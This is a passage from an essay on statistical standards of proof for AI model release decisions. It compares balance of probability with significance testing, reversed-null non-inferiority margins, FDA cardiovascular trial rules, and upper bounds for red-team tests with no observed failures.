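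In *Playing Dumb on Statistical Significance*, Schachtman (2015) accused Oreskes of confusing statistical significance with the burden of proof. She had compared the 95 percent standard to refusing a bet in Las Vegas with a nearly 95 percent chance of winning, which is the same mistake as the 85 percent certainty in the Wyeth case. He also argued that calling someone a victim assumes the harm that the evidence is supposed to establish. On second-hand smoke, he said the agency's plan had called for a 95 percent interval and its scientists changed it afterwards.

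The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reposted Schachtman's article in *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence* (Error Statistics, 2015). At first she partly defended Oreskes, because she thought Oreskes meant an informal standard for policy, where costs and background knowledge matter. In the comments she conceded that the Las Vegas comparison was a mistake. Schachtman accepted that people adjust informal standards to the costs, though not as freely as Oreskes suggested.

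Oreskes was wrong about what 95 percent means, but her complaint about missed harms doesn't depend on that mistake. In the invented trial, a test at the 5 percent level misses a true 15-point rise about half the time. We can see that this is a poor way to protect the public without converting a p-value into a probability. But larger trials or a looser significance level would also miss fewer dangers, so her complaint doesn't by itself favour the balance of probability.

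Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021) argue more carefully, in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change should routinely report what is "more likely than not", because that is what most civil courts need to know. Their best example is a 2019 study of tropical cyclones. When its 11 authors guarded against false positives at the 95 percent level, they had low confidence that humans had affected the storms' intensity in any ocean basin. When they asked what was more likely than not, ten concluded that the strongest cyclones had become more intense on average since the early 1980s, and eight that human influence had contributed.

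Lloyd and colleagues admit that the lower standard leads to more false claims of causation, and they don't say which error is worse. They argue that scientists should be able to give courts an answer in the form that courts use. That is reasonable, but it has a drawback. In the cyclone study, each author made a personal judgement about what was more likely than not, and they disagreed.

Schachtman's most useful point for AI developers is that such statistics cover only random error. The 87 percent in the invented trial doesn't reflect whether the volunteers resemble real attackers or the task resembles a real weapon. If they don't, the true probability could be much higher or lower.

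### From the courtroom to the release decision

The arguments for using the balance of probability in AI releases come from law and regulation, and some of them don't fit AI releases well. A court has to settle a dispute on the evidence the parties bring, whereas a developer can delay a release and collect more evidence.

Courts also often ask whether a product caused one person's injury. Lloyd and colleagues explain that American plaintiffs have proved this by showing that the defendant's behaviour at least doubled the risk. In the invented trial, the success rate rose by only half, from 20 to 30 percent. If the model hindered nobody, about one in three of the people who succeeded with it did so because of it, so any one of them would more likely than not have succeeded anyway. The same would be true of a rise to 35 percent, which the developer had decided was too dangerous. This test would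 be far too lenient for a developer, which has to consider everyone who might use its model.

The standard also allows a release when the evidence is almost evenly divided. If a developer released 100 models that were each 51 percent likely to be safe enough, and those probabilities were accurate, about 49 of the models would be too dangerous. In the invented trial, with 17 successes instead of 15, the chance that the rise exceeded the margin would be about 43 percent, and the developer would still release the model.

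A civil court can accept this because it considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, but it's much harder to accept when false reassurance is the worse mistake. Legal systems often require stronger proof. According to *Evidentiary standards*, American courts require "clear and convincing evidence" in more important civil cases, and Chinese civil courts require a claim to be "highly probable". A developer could also borrow the English courts' separate test for predictions. In the invented trial, it could find that the model helps people, at 87 percent, and then ask whether there was a real possibility that someone would use that help to do serious harm.

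### Releasing a model with almost no evidence

A developer might also release a model because it seemed safe before anyone tested it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model raises the success rate by 15 points and a 90 percent chance that it makes no difference. The developer then tests only ten people with the model and ten without, and again 30 percent succeed with it and 20 percent without. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the probability of danger rises from 10 percent to about 11 percent. The model is then 89 percent likely to be safe, but that figure comes almost entirely from what the developer believed before the test.

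The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished between how probable a conclusion is and the weight of the evidence behind it. More evidence can add weight even if it leaves the probability unchanged. A decision on the balance of probability depends only on the probability, so it would be the same for this developer as for one that tested a thousand people and also ended up at 89 percent.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem for courts, known as the gatecrasher paradox. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of a ticket and offer no other evidence. The probability that this person didn't pay is 50.1 percent, so on the balance of probability the organisers should win. They could also sue every other spectator and win, including the 499 who paid.

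Kaye thinks the organisers should lose because they could easily have found better evidence, and a court may count its absence against them. He is less sure they should lose if they had a good excuse for relying on numbers alone. This rule is sensible for developers too. A developer shouldn't benefit from its optimistic prior if it could have run a proper trial and chose not to. It has a better reason to rely on background knowledge if it can't run a test because testing would be dangerous or illegal.

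Without such a rule, an optimistic developer has little reason to test. If it already thinks the model is probably safe enough, it can release it immediately, and a test could only delay or prevent the release. A small test can also wrongly reassure the developer. Under the "probably some added danger" rule, a test with ten people in each group would miss a true 15-point rise about 22 percent of the time, and one with 50 would miss it about 4 percent of the time. A developer could also check the results as they came in and stop the test as soon as they looked favourable, and the posterior probability would be the same as if it had planned to stop there.

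Mayo objects to statistical methods that ignore this kind of selection. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, a talk on auditing AI systems published by Error Statistics, she argued that a claim lacks good grounds if little has been done to find out whether it is wrong. She was discussing claims about fairness and explanations, but the principle applies equally to a claim that a model is safe. Requiring a minimum amount of testing before anyone calculates a posterior would meet much of her objection, but it would add a second standard to the balance of probability.

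### When assessors start with different priors

Suppose two assessors agree that the model in the invented trial either makes no difference or raises success by 15 points. The observed rise of 10 points fits a 15-point effect slightly better, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The first assessor, who began by giving this dangerous effect a 30 percent probability, moves to about 41 percent and wants to release the model. The second, who began at 50 percent, moves to about 62 percent and wants to hold it back.

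Kaye described a real dispute of this kind over lie detectors. The psychologist David Raskin claimed that one could have between 77 and 92 percent "confidence" in a polygraph result suggesting that a suspect had lied. These figures were genuine posterior probabilities, but they depended on how accurate the test was and how many suspects lied. Raskin got them by putting two sets of estimates into the same formula.

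A judge faces the same difficulty, but has no stake in the outcome and publishes reasons that a higher court can review. A developer often profits from a release, and its prior may be little more than an impression its staff formed while building the model. An outsider who sees only the posterior can't tell whether it depends mainly on the evidence or on the prior.

The assessors could publish their priors, or work out how low a prior would have to be to justify release. In the invented trial, anyone with a prior above about 38 percent would conclude that the 15-point rise was more likely than not. More data would also help. If the developer tested 200 people in each group and found the same success rates, the likelihood ratio would be about 7. The two assessors would move to about 75 and 88 percent, and both would hold the model back. But a third assessor with a prior of 1 percent would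 reach only about 7 percent, and would still release it.

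## Requiring proof that the danger is below a stated margin

A developer can keep the 95 percent bar but change which claim has to meet it. It starts by presuming that the model is too dangerous, and releases it only if the data reject that presumption. No trial can show that a model adds exactly zero danger, but a large enough trial can show that the added danger is smaller than some stated amount. The developer therefore needs a margin, and the null hypothesis becomes:

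success rate with the model − success rate without it ≥ margin

The 5 percent now limits the chance of false reassurance in a release decision. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) describes it as a cap on the chance of falsely claiming that an effect is negligible. If the margin is 15 points and a model truly raises success by 15 points, the developer will clear it about 5 percent of the time, whether the study recruits 50 people or 5,000. More dangerous models will pass less often. With 50 people in each group, a model that truly raised success by 20 points would pass about 2 percent of the time.

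### The invented trial with the presumption reversed

In the invented trial, 10 of 50 people succeeded without the model and 15 of 50 with it, and the margin was 15 points.

1. The observed rise is 10 points.
2. The null hypothesis no longer treats the two groups as alike, so the developer estimates the variability of each separately. The standard error is the square root of (0.2 × 0.8 / 50) + (0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 8.6 points.
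3. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 1.645 standard errors above the observed rise: 10 + 1.645 × 8.6, or about 24 points.
4. Because 24 is more than 15, the developer can't reject the claim that the danger is at or above the margin. The p-value for that claim is 0.28.

The same data showed "no significant uplift", but the developer has not shown that the model is safe enough, so it would hold the model back.

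If ten people succeeded in the group without the model, the developer could release the model only if no more than ten succeeded with it. Showing that the model is dangerous took at least 18 successes with it. A result from 11 to 17 shows neither that the model is dangerous nor that the danger is below the margin, so release depends on the developer's default.

Small trials now fail safe models instead of passing dangerous ones:

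| People in each group | Harmless models held back | True 15-point rises released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 63% | about 5% |
| 50 | 41% | about 5% |
| 100 | 16% | about 5% |
| 200 | 2% | about 5% |

For an 80 percent chance of clearing a model that makes no difference, the developer needs about 88 people in each group. For the same chance of clearing a model that truly raises the danger by 5 points, it needs about 215 people in each group, and for a rise of 10 points about 915, even though it has already decided that it can tolerate both.

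This is a serious drawback, especially when each participant has to spend weeks in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejected formal testing partly because, in its view, nobody currently uses uplift studies to make a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single unambiguous answer. A developer can weigh a small trial alongside other evidence, but if it cites the trial as evidence that the model is safe, the upper bound shows how much danger the trial ruled out.

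Reversing the null hypothesis also removes the incentive to run small trials, because a developer that wants to release its model now has a reason to recruit more people. However, it rewards trials that underestimate the model's effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people in the comparison group may secretly use a model, and that people may not follow instructions about using AI. Both problems can shrink the observed difference. Suppose a model truly adds 15 points, but a third of the people who receive it never use it. The expected rise falls to 10 points, and a trial with 200 people in each group would clear the model about 30% of the time instead of 5%. A developer therefore has to show both that the upper bound is low enough and that participants given the model used it.

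### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. They use it when a new treatment has some other advantage, such as a lower price, and they only need to show that it isn't much worse than the old one. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the textbook version, in which the null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance. In an uplift trial, success at the harmful task is bad, so the signs are reversed and the null hypothesis is that the model raises success by at least the margin.

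A confidence interval makes the test easier to run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends declaring the margin, calculating a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, and checking that the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. In an uplift trial, the upper end of the interval must be below the margin.

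Using the upper limit of a two-sided 95 percent interval is slightly stricter than the calculation above. The interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains, this is the same as running a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level. In the invented trial, the upper limit is about 27 points instead of 24, and the developer would need about 112 people in each group instead of 88. Both methods are called "95 percent", but if the true danger is exactly at the margin, the calculation above is twice as likely to give false reassurance.

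An equivalence test asks whether an effect is small in both directions. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST, in which the researcher has to reject both the claim that the effect is at least as large as the margin and the claim that it is at least as far below zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, describes the procedure and takes the larger of the two p-values as the result. In the invented trial, the p-values are 0.28 for a rise of 15 points and about 0.002 for a fall of 15 points, so the result is 0.28. The second test adds nothing to a release decision, because a fall would mean that the model makes people worse at building weapons, which is no reason to delay release.

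A large study can find an effect that is both statistically significant and smaller than the margin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on safety questions, both directly and inside "scaffolds", the software that lets a model work through a task in stages. Across 60,112 scored answers, one scaffold called ReAct lowered measured safety by 0.8 points on average. The drop was significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had registered beforehand. In the invented trial with 1,000 people in each group, any observed rise between about 3 and 12 points would show both that the model adds danger and that it adds less than the 15 points the developer had said it would tolerate.

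Averages can hide larger effects. Gringras found that one model's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell by 16.8 points with a different scaffold, while another's rose by 18.8. Similarly, a model that helps most people very little but helps trained biologists a great deal could pass an uplift trial, unless the developer sets a margin for each group and recruits enough people from each group to test it.

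### Choosing the margin

The margin is a value judgement, and it can matter more than the 95 percent. A generous margin makes passing easy:

| Margin | Invented trial (upper bound 24 points) | People needed in each group if the model makes no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | Fails | about 790 |
| 10 points | Fails | about 200 |
| 15 points | Fails | about 88 |
| 25 points | Passes | about 32 |

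A developer with a margin of 25 percentage points could truthfully announce that it had shown its model to be safe "at the 95 percent level". But a rise just below that margin on a real weapon-building task would mean nearly 25 more successes for every 100 people who tried.

AI researchers have chosen different margins. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), which tests whether a technique for speeding up models makes them less safe, allows 3 points where Gringras allows 2. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* also uses 2 points, and notes that this is the smallest margin its comparisons could show. Choosing a margin this way is sensible for an affordable study of accuracy, but the amount of danger the public should accept doesn't depend on how precisely a developer can measure it. The guide for engineers advises basing the margin on something that matters in practice instead of picking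 a round number. For a dangerous ability, that would be the expected harm, which depends on how many people might try to use it and how much damage each success would do.

Koobs and Koning think researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively, and should report the upper bound itself instead of testing against a margin. In the invented trial, the developer would report with 95 percent confidence that the rise is below 24 points, and leave others to decide whether that is acceptable. If more uplift always means more harm, the bound also gives a ceiling on the harm, with the same confidence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* already does something similar, reporting the tightest margin that its data support.

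Koobs and Koning quote critics who object that a trial is certain to pass if its margin is taken from its own data. If the developer adopted 24 points as its margin after the trial and then repeated the trial exactly, it would have only about an even chance of passing. Koobs and Koning reply that a figure should be judged by whether it helps people make decisions, and an upper bound helps people who disagree about the margin.

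They are right about what to publish, because readers with margins of 10 and 30 points can use the same bound. But the developer should still commit to its own margin before the trial, so that it can't accept whatever it finds. Drug regulators still require this. According to Koobs and Koning, the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), open for comment until May 2026, keeps the fixed margin.

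### A fivefold increase as the effect of concern

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies this approach to harmful uplift. The paper recommends 95 percent power, a lenient correction for multiple comparisons, and publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected p-values. If a result is not significant, researchers should run two one-sided tests before claiming safety, using policy-relevant limits set in advance.

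Requiring adequate power and requiring an equivalence test give similar protection when a trial is large enough. A trial needs about 190 people in each group to have 95 percent power to detect a 15-point rise. At that size, an ordinary test becomes significant at an observed rise of about 7.5 points, and an equivalence test clears models up to almost the same figure. But if half the volunteers drop out, the ordinary test will miss dangerous models more often, and the equivalence test will hold back safe models more often.

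Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might be a safety concern. The danger this represents depends on the baseline. In the invented trial, where 20 percent of people succeed unaided, a fivefold increase would mean everyone succeeds with the model. The developer's 15-point margin is a ratio of only 1.75. In the RAND study of attack planning, the internet-only teams averaged 3.5 on a scale that ended at 9, so no model could have raised their score fivefold. The highest ratio in Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past trials is 2.5, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

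A fivefold threshold is more plausible for tasks at which people rarely succeed, but it is hard to test on those tasks. If the model raises success from 1 percent to 5 percent, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 390 people in each group for 95 percent power. If it raises success from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent, the same test needs about 4,000 in each group.

If at least one person succeeds with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, because the model has enabled someone to do a harmful task they couldn't do before. That makes sense if people can't do the task unaided, but a small trial can't establish this. Suppose 1 percent of people succeed whether or not they have the model. In a trial with 50 people in each group, there is about a 24 percent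 chance that nobody succeeds without the model and at least one person succeeds with it, which would give an infinite ratio even though the model makes no difference. If nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio is undefined, and the developer has to work out how much danger a trial with no successes can rule out.

A margin in percentage points avoids these problems and is closer to what the public cares about. Rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent and from 15 to 75 percent are both fivefold, but the first adds four successes per 1,000 attempts and the second adds 600. The ratio is still worth reporting because a large proportional change can fall below a margin in points. A 15-point margin would be far too generous for a catastrophic task, for example, if a model raised success from 0.1 to 5 percent and was still well below it.

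### Heart risk from diabetes drugs

From 2008 to 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a reversed null hypothesis for new diabetes drugs. It approved diabetes drugs because they lowered blood sugar, but some seemed to harm the heart, according to an FDA background paper (2018). In trials, 35 of 2,374 patients taking muraglitazar died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 taking something else. A 2007 analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent.

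Companies' approval trials were too small to settle such questions. The trials for three drugs under review in 2008 (saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin) had recorded only 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. If two groups of equal size split 18 events evenly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their risks would run from about 0.4 to 2.5.

The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (December 2008) recommended that companies show that a new diabetes drug "will not result in an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk". It set two margins for the ratio of the risk with the drug to the risk without it. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's two-sided 95 percent confidence interval had to be below 1.8, which rules out an 80 percent increase. If the upper end was above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that the ratio was below 1.3. This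 applied to every new diabetes drug, even if earlier trials had shown no sign of heart trouble.

Most of the FDA's outside advisers had favoured a limit between 1.2 and 1.4. The agency's slides for a 2018 meeting, which open with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018), show how much more a strict margin costs:

| Margin | Events needed for 90 percent power | Patient-years needed, at 3 events per 100 a year | Highest estimate that still passes |
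| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 122 | 4,067 | 1.26 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 20,367 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 154,233 | 1.04 |

With two margins, patients could get a drug while its maker collected better evidence, but this meant tolerating more uncertainty in the meantime. An early analysis of alogliptin, based on 83 events, gave an upper bound of 1.5, which met the first margin but not the second. The full trial recorded 621 events and lowered the bound to 1.16.

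The FDA also guarded against relying on the upper bound alone. A very large trial could estimate that a drug raises risk by 50 percent and still put the upper bound below 1.8. In its 2008 guidance, the FDA warned that such a result "would not be reassuring". A developer could adopt the same safeguard by not approving a model's release automatically when a trial shows a clear rise in danger, even if the rise is below the margin.

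By October 2018, companies had completed these trials for eight drugs, and all eight met the 1.3 margin. The saxagliptin trial followed 16,492 patients and found a ratio of 1.00, with an upper bound of 1.12. Some drugs also protected the heart. In the empagliflozin trial, 3.7 percent of patients taking the drug died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9 percent of those taking a placebo. According to *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*, the trials revealed unexpected benefits, including for the kidneys, that changed how doctors treat diabetes.

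The trials also found harms that the margins didn't cover. Saxagliptin increased hospital admissions for heart failure by 27 percent, semaglutide patients had more eye disease, and canagliflozin patients had more amputations. A drug could pass the FDA's test and still be dangerous in another way. Similarly, an AI model could pass a test of biological uplift and still help people with cyberattacks.

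The FDA's advisers voted 10–9 in 2018 to keep requiring proof for every drug, although most wanted changes, according to Healio's *FDA committee narrowly supports continued CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018). The agency withdrew the guidance anyway in March 2020, explaining in the Federal Register (2020) that none of the trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow) and that some had found a reduced risk. The draft replacement, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of testing on the drug, including at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, instead of setting a universal margin. Companies may still have to rule out a particular level of risk if there is a specific reason for concern.

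The margins were useful even though every drug passed, because in 2008 nobody could tell which drugs were safe, and 18 events would not have been enough to show it. But each reassuring trial made it less likely that the next drug would be dangerous, which weakened the case for presuming danger. An AI developer might make the same argument after several models had passed their uplift trials. The argument would be less convincing if the next model was much more capable, because the earlier trials would have measured the help people got from weaker models.

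## What a test with no observed failures shows about rare harms

Many safety tests have no comparison group. The developer sends the model a set of dangerous prompts and counts the harmful replies, often finding none. The developer can still reverse the null hypothesis, but the margin is now a rate, such as one harmful reply per 100 prompts, and the null hypothesis is that the model's true rate is at or above that margin.

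An ordinary significance test doesn't help interpret a test with no observed failures. If the null hypothesis is that the model never gives a harmful reply, such a result can't reject it, however many prompts the developer tried.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

Suppose each prompt independently has the same probability, p, of producing a harmful reply.

1. The chance that one prompt produces a harmless reply is 1 − p.
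2. The chance that all n prompts do is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174.

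The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper bound at about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small rates, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 0.58 percent. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a study has a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for studies of more than 30 people. It also works for uplift trials. If 50 people use the model and all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 6 percent.

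The bound is the highest rate of harm that the test did not rule out, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. At a rate of 0.57 percent, a model that received a million such requests would give about 5,700 harmful replies.

Developers can choose another confidence level by replacing the 0.05, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out. At 50 percent confidence, 520 clean prompts give an upper bound of 0.13 percent. With a flat prior, there is also about a 50 percent chance that the true rate is below 0.13 percent. So if the margin were 0.2 percent, the model would pass on the balance of probability but fail the 95 percent test. However, a flat prior is hard to defend here, because it treats a harmful reply rate of 90 percent as just as likely as a rate near zero.

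### Rare harms need very large tests

The number of clean prompts a developer needs rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm:

| Rate to rule out | Clean prompts needed, 50 percent confidence | Clean prompts needed, 95 percent confidence | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 69 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 percent | 693 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01 percent | 6,932 | 29,956 | 95% |
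| 0.001 percent | 69,315 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven had at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a rate of 1 percent, but none had enough to rule out 0.1 percent. The largest, with 2,100 questions, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety and doesn't try to provoke harmful replies.

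Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

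That is the most favourable case. If the cars killed people 20 percent less often than human drivers do, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing an improvement at 95 percent confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in the calculation. It still doesn't report a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. It does report one for crashes involving serious injury or death, which are more common than deaths alone. Its cars had 95 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. According to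 Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Waymo collected this evidence by putting its cars on public roads, whereas an AI developer needs an answer before release. Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. A developer that combines failure-free tests of several models has to assume that the newest is at least as safe as the others, which is what it is trying to find out. Running a prompt costs much less than driving a mile. A developer could afford to run 300,000 prompts, but it would struggle to write 300,000 that were realistic and different enough from one another to count as separate tests.

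### How much a clean result should change the odds

A model that gives harmful replies to 1 percent of prompts has a 5 percent chance of passing a 299-prompt test, meaning that it gives no harmful replies. The chance that a model that passes is this dangerous also depends on how likely that was before the test. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its model has the 1 percent rate and a 10 percent chance that it never gives harmful replies. After the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous is still about 31 percent. If the developer had initially put the chance of danger at 10 percent, that probability would be about 0.5 percent.

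Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by its likelihood ratio, which for n prompts is:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))ⁿ

Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful replies to 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05 percent. A dangerous model would then be (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, times as likely as an acceptable one to get through 520 prompts without a harmful reply. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. Someone who began at even odds that the model was dangerous would lower that probability only from 50 to 44 percent after seeing this result.

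The result is weak partly because the two rates are close, but mainly because both are so low. Even if the alternative were a model that never gives harmful replies, the ratio would be 0.59, and the probability of danger would fall only to 37 percent. The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. If the dangerous rate were 1 percent and the acceptable rate 0.5 percent, the ratio would be 0.07, and the probability of danger would fall from even odds to about 7 percent.

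To cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of ten, a developer needs 458 prompts with no failures if the dangerous failure rate is 1 percent, 4,602 if it is 0.1 percent and about 46,000 if it is 0.01 percent. These figures assume that the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one. Kaur bases the reduction a developer should require on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back an acceptable one. Even 100,000 independent prompts would not be enough to halve the odds if the dangerous rate were below about 0.0014 percent. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

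Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful reply. This is true with 520 prompts and rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, but it is easy to misread because both results favor the lower rate. A model with a 1 percent rate would give about five harmful replies, so seeing only one is evidence for the 0.5 percent rate, with a likelihood ratio of 0.15. At rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, one harmful reply favors the higher rate, but only weakly, with a ratio of 1.54.

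These calculations are about how often a model gives harmful replies, but for some dangers the developer needs to know whether the model can do something at all. If an expert confirms that it has produced working instructions for a weapon, hundreds of refusals don't make that reply less dangerous.

### When a developer can call a capability absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the same reversed null hypothesis in a one-sided test. The developer counts how many times the model succeeds at a dangerous task, and can call the capability "absent" only by showing that the true success rate is below a chosen threshold.

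Applying this test to published evaluations showed that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Their framework also covers tests with some failures, which matters because requiring none holds back many acceptable models. If the threshold is 1 percent and a model's true rate is 0.5 percent, the model has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful reply. With a larger test of 473 prompts, a developer could see one harmful reply and still rule out a rate of 1 percent, and with 628 prompts it could see two.

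Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose reducing the number of trials with a sequential test, which lets the developer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, describes the method. After each trial, the developer calculates the likelihood ratio for all the data so far and stops if it crosses an upper or lower limit.

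For example, suppose a developer wants to distinguish a harmful-reply rate of 1 percent from a rate of 0.1 percent, with about a 5 percent chance of each error. Each harmless reply multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.991, and each harmful reply multiplies it by 10. The developer concludes that the model is dangerous if the ratio reaches 19, and acceptable if it falls to 1/19. A model that gave no harmful replies would pass after 326 prompts. A model with a rate of 0.1 percent would need about 410 prompts on average, about 35 percent fewer than the 628 in a test of fixed size. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent.

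Because the developer fixes both limits in advance, it can't simply stop when the results happen to look good.

The paper also provides corrections for testing several capabilities at once, including Bonferroni's. With the null hypothesis reversed, the Bonferroni correction makes it harder to release a model. To claim that ten capabilities are all rarer than 1 percent, with no more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong about any of them, a developer would need 528 clean prompts for each instead of 299. But the developer doesn't need the correction if it will release the model only when all ten tests come out clean, because a model with even one dangerous capability would pass the test for that capability no more than 5 percent of the time.

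### Prompts that are too much alike

All of these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but people often write a few basic requests and reword them many times. Suppose a set of 520 prompts consists of 26 requests, each worded in 20 ways. If the model always treats the 20 versions alike, the developer has in effect run 26 trials, and the upper bound is 11 percent instead of 0.57 percent.

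Usually the versions are only partly alike. Statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Dividing 520 by 2.9 gives the equivalent of about 179 independent prompts, so the upper bound is about 1.7 percent.

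Kaur warns that this is only an approximation when the test has no failures, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate of harmful replies vary from group to group. In this example, the model gives an upper bound of about 1.1 percent, which is lower than the bound from the design effect but still nearly twice the bound for independent prompts.

Developers can create the same problem by sampling several replies to each prompt. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four produced a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal. But it sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 replies, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful reply, but not the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

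### Test prompts and real use

A result with no failures applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Most of those users weren't trying to cause harm, though, which weakens this as evidence against the test sets. Real attackers might write prompts much like AdvBench's, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

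In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared models' results on "Challenging Prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave, with their behaviour after release. GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4 both had a failure rate of 0.0 percent on the prompts about extremism. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. Even with perfectly realistic prompts, a developer would need to test about 65,000 without a failure to rule out a rate of 4.6 per 100,000.

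Williams and colleagues tried a more realistic test. They took users' past conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the Challenging Prompts. It was less reliable at predicting exact rates, and its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

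A test that uses realistic prompts can still miss rare harms. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including one. Old conversations may also contain few examples of what people will try once they have a more capable model.

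### Weak tests and positive controls

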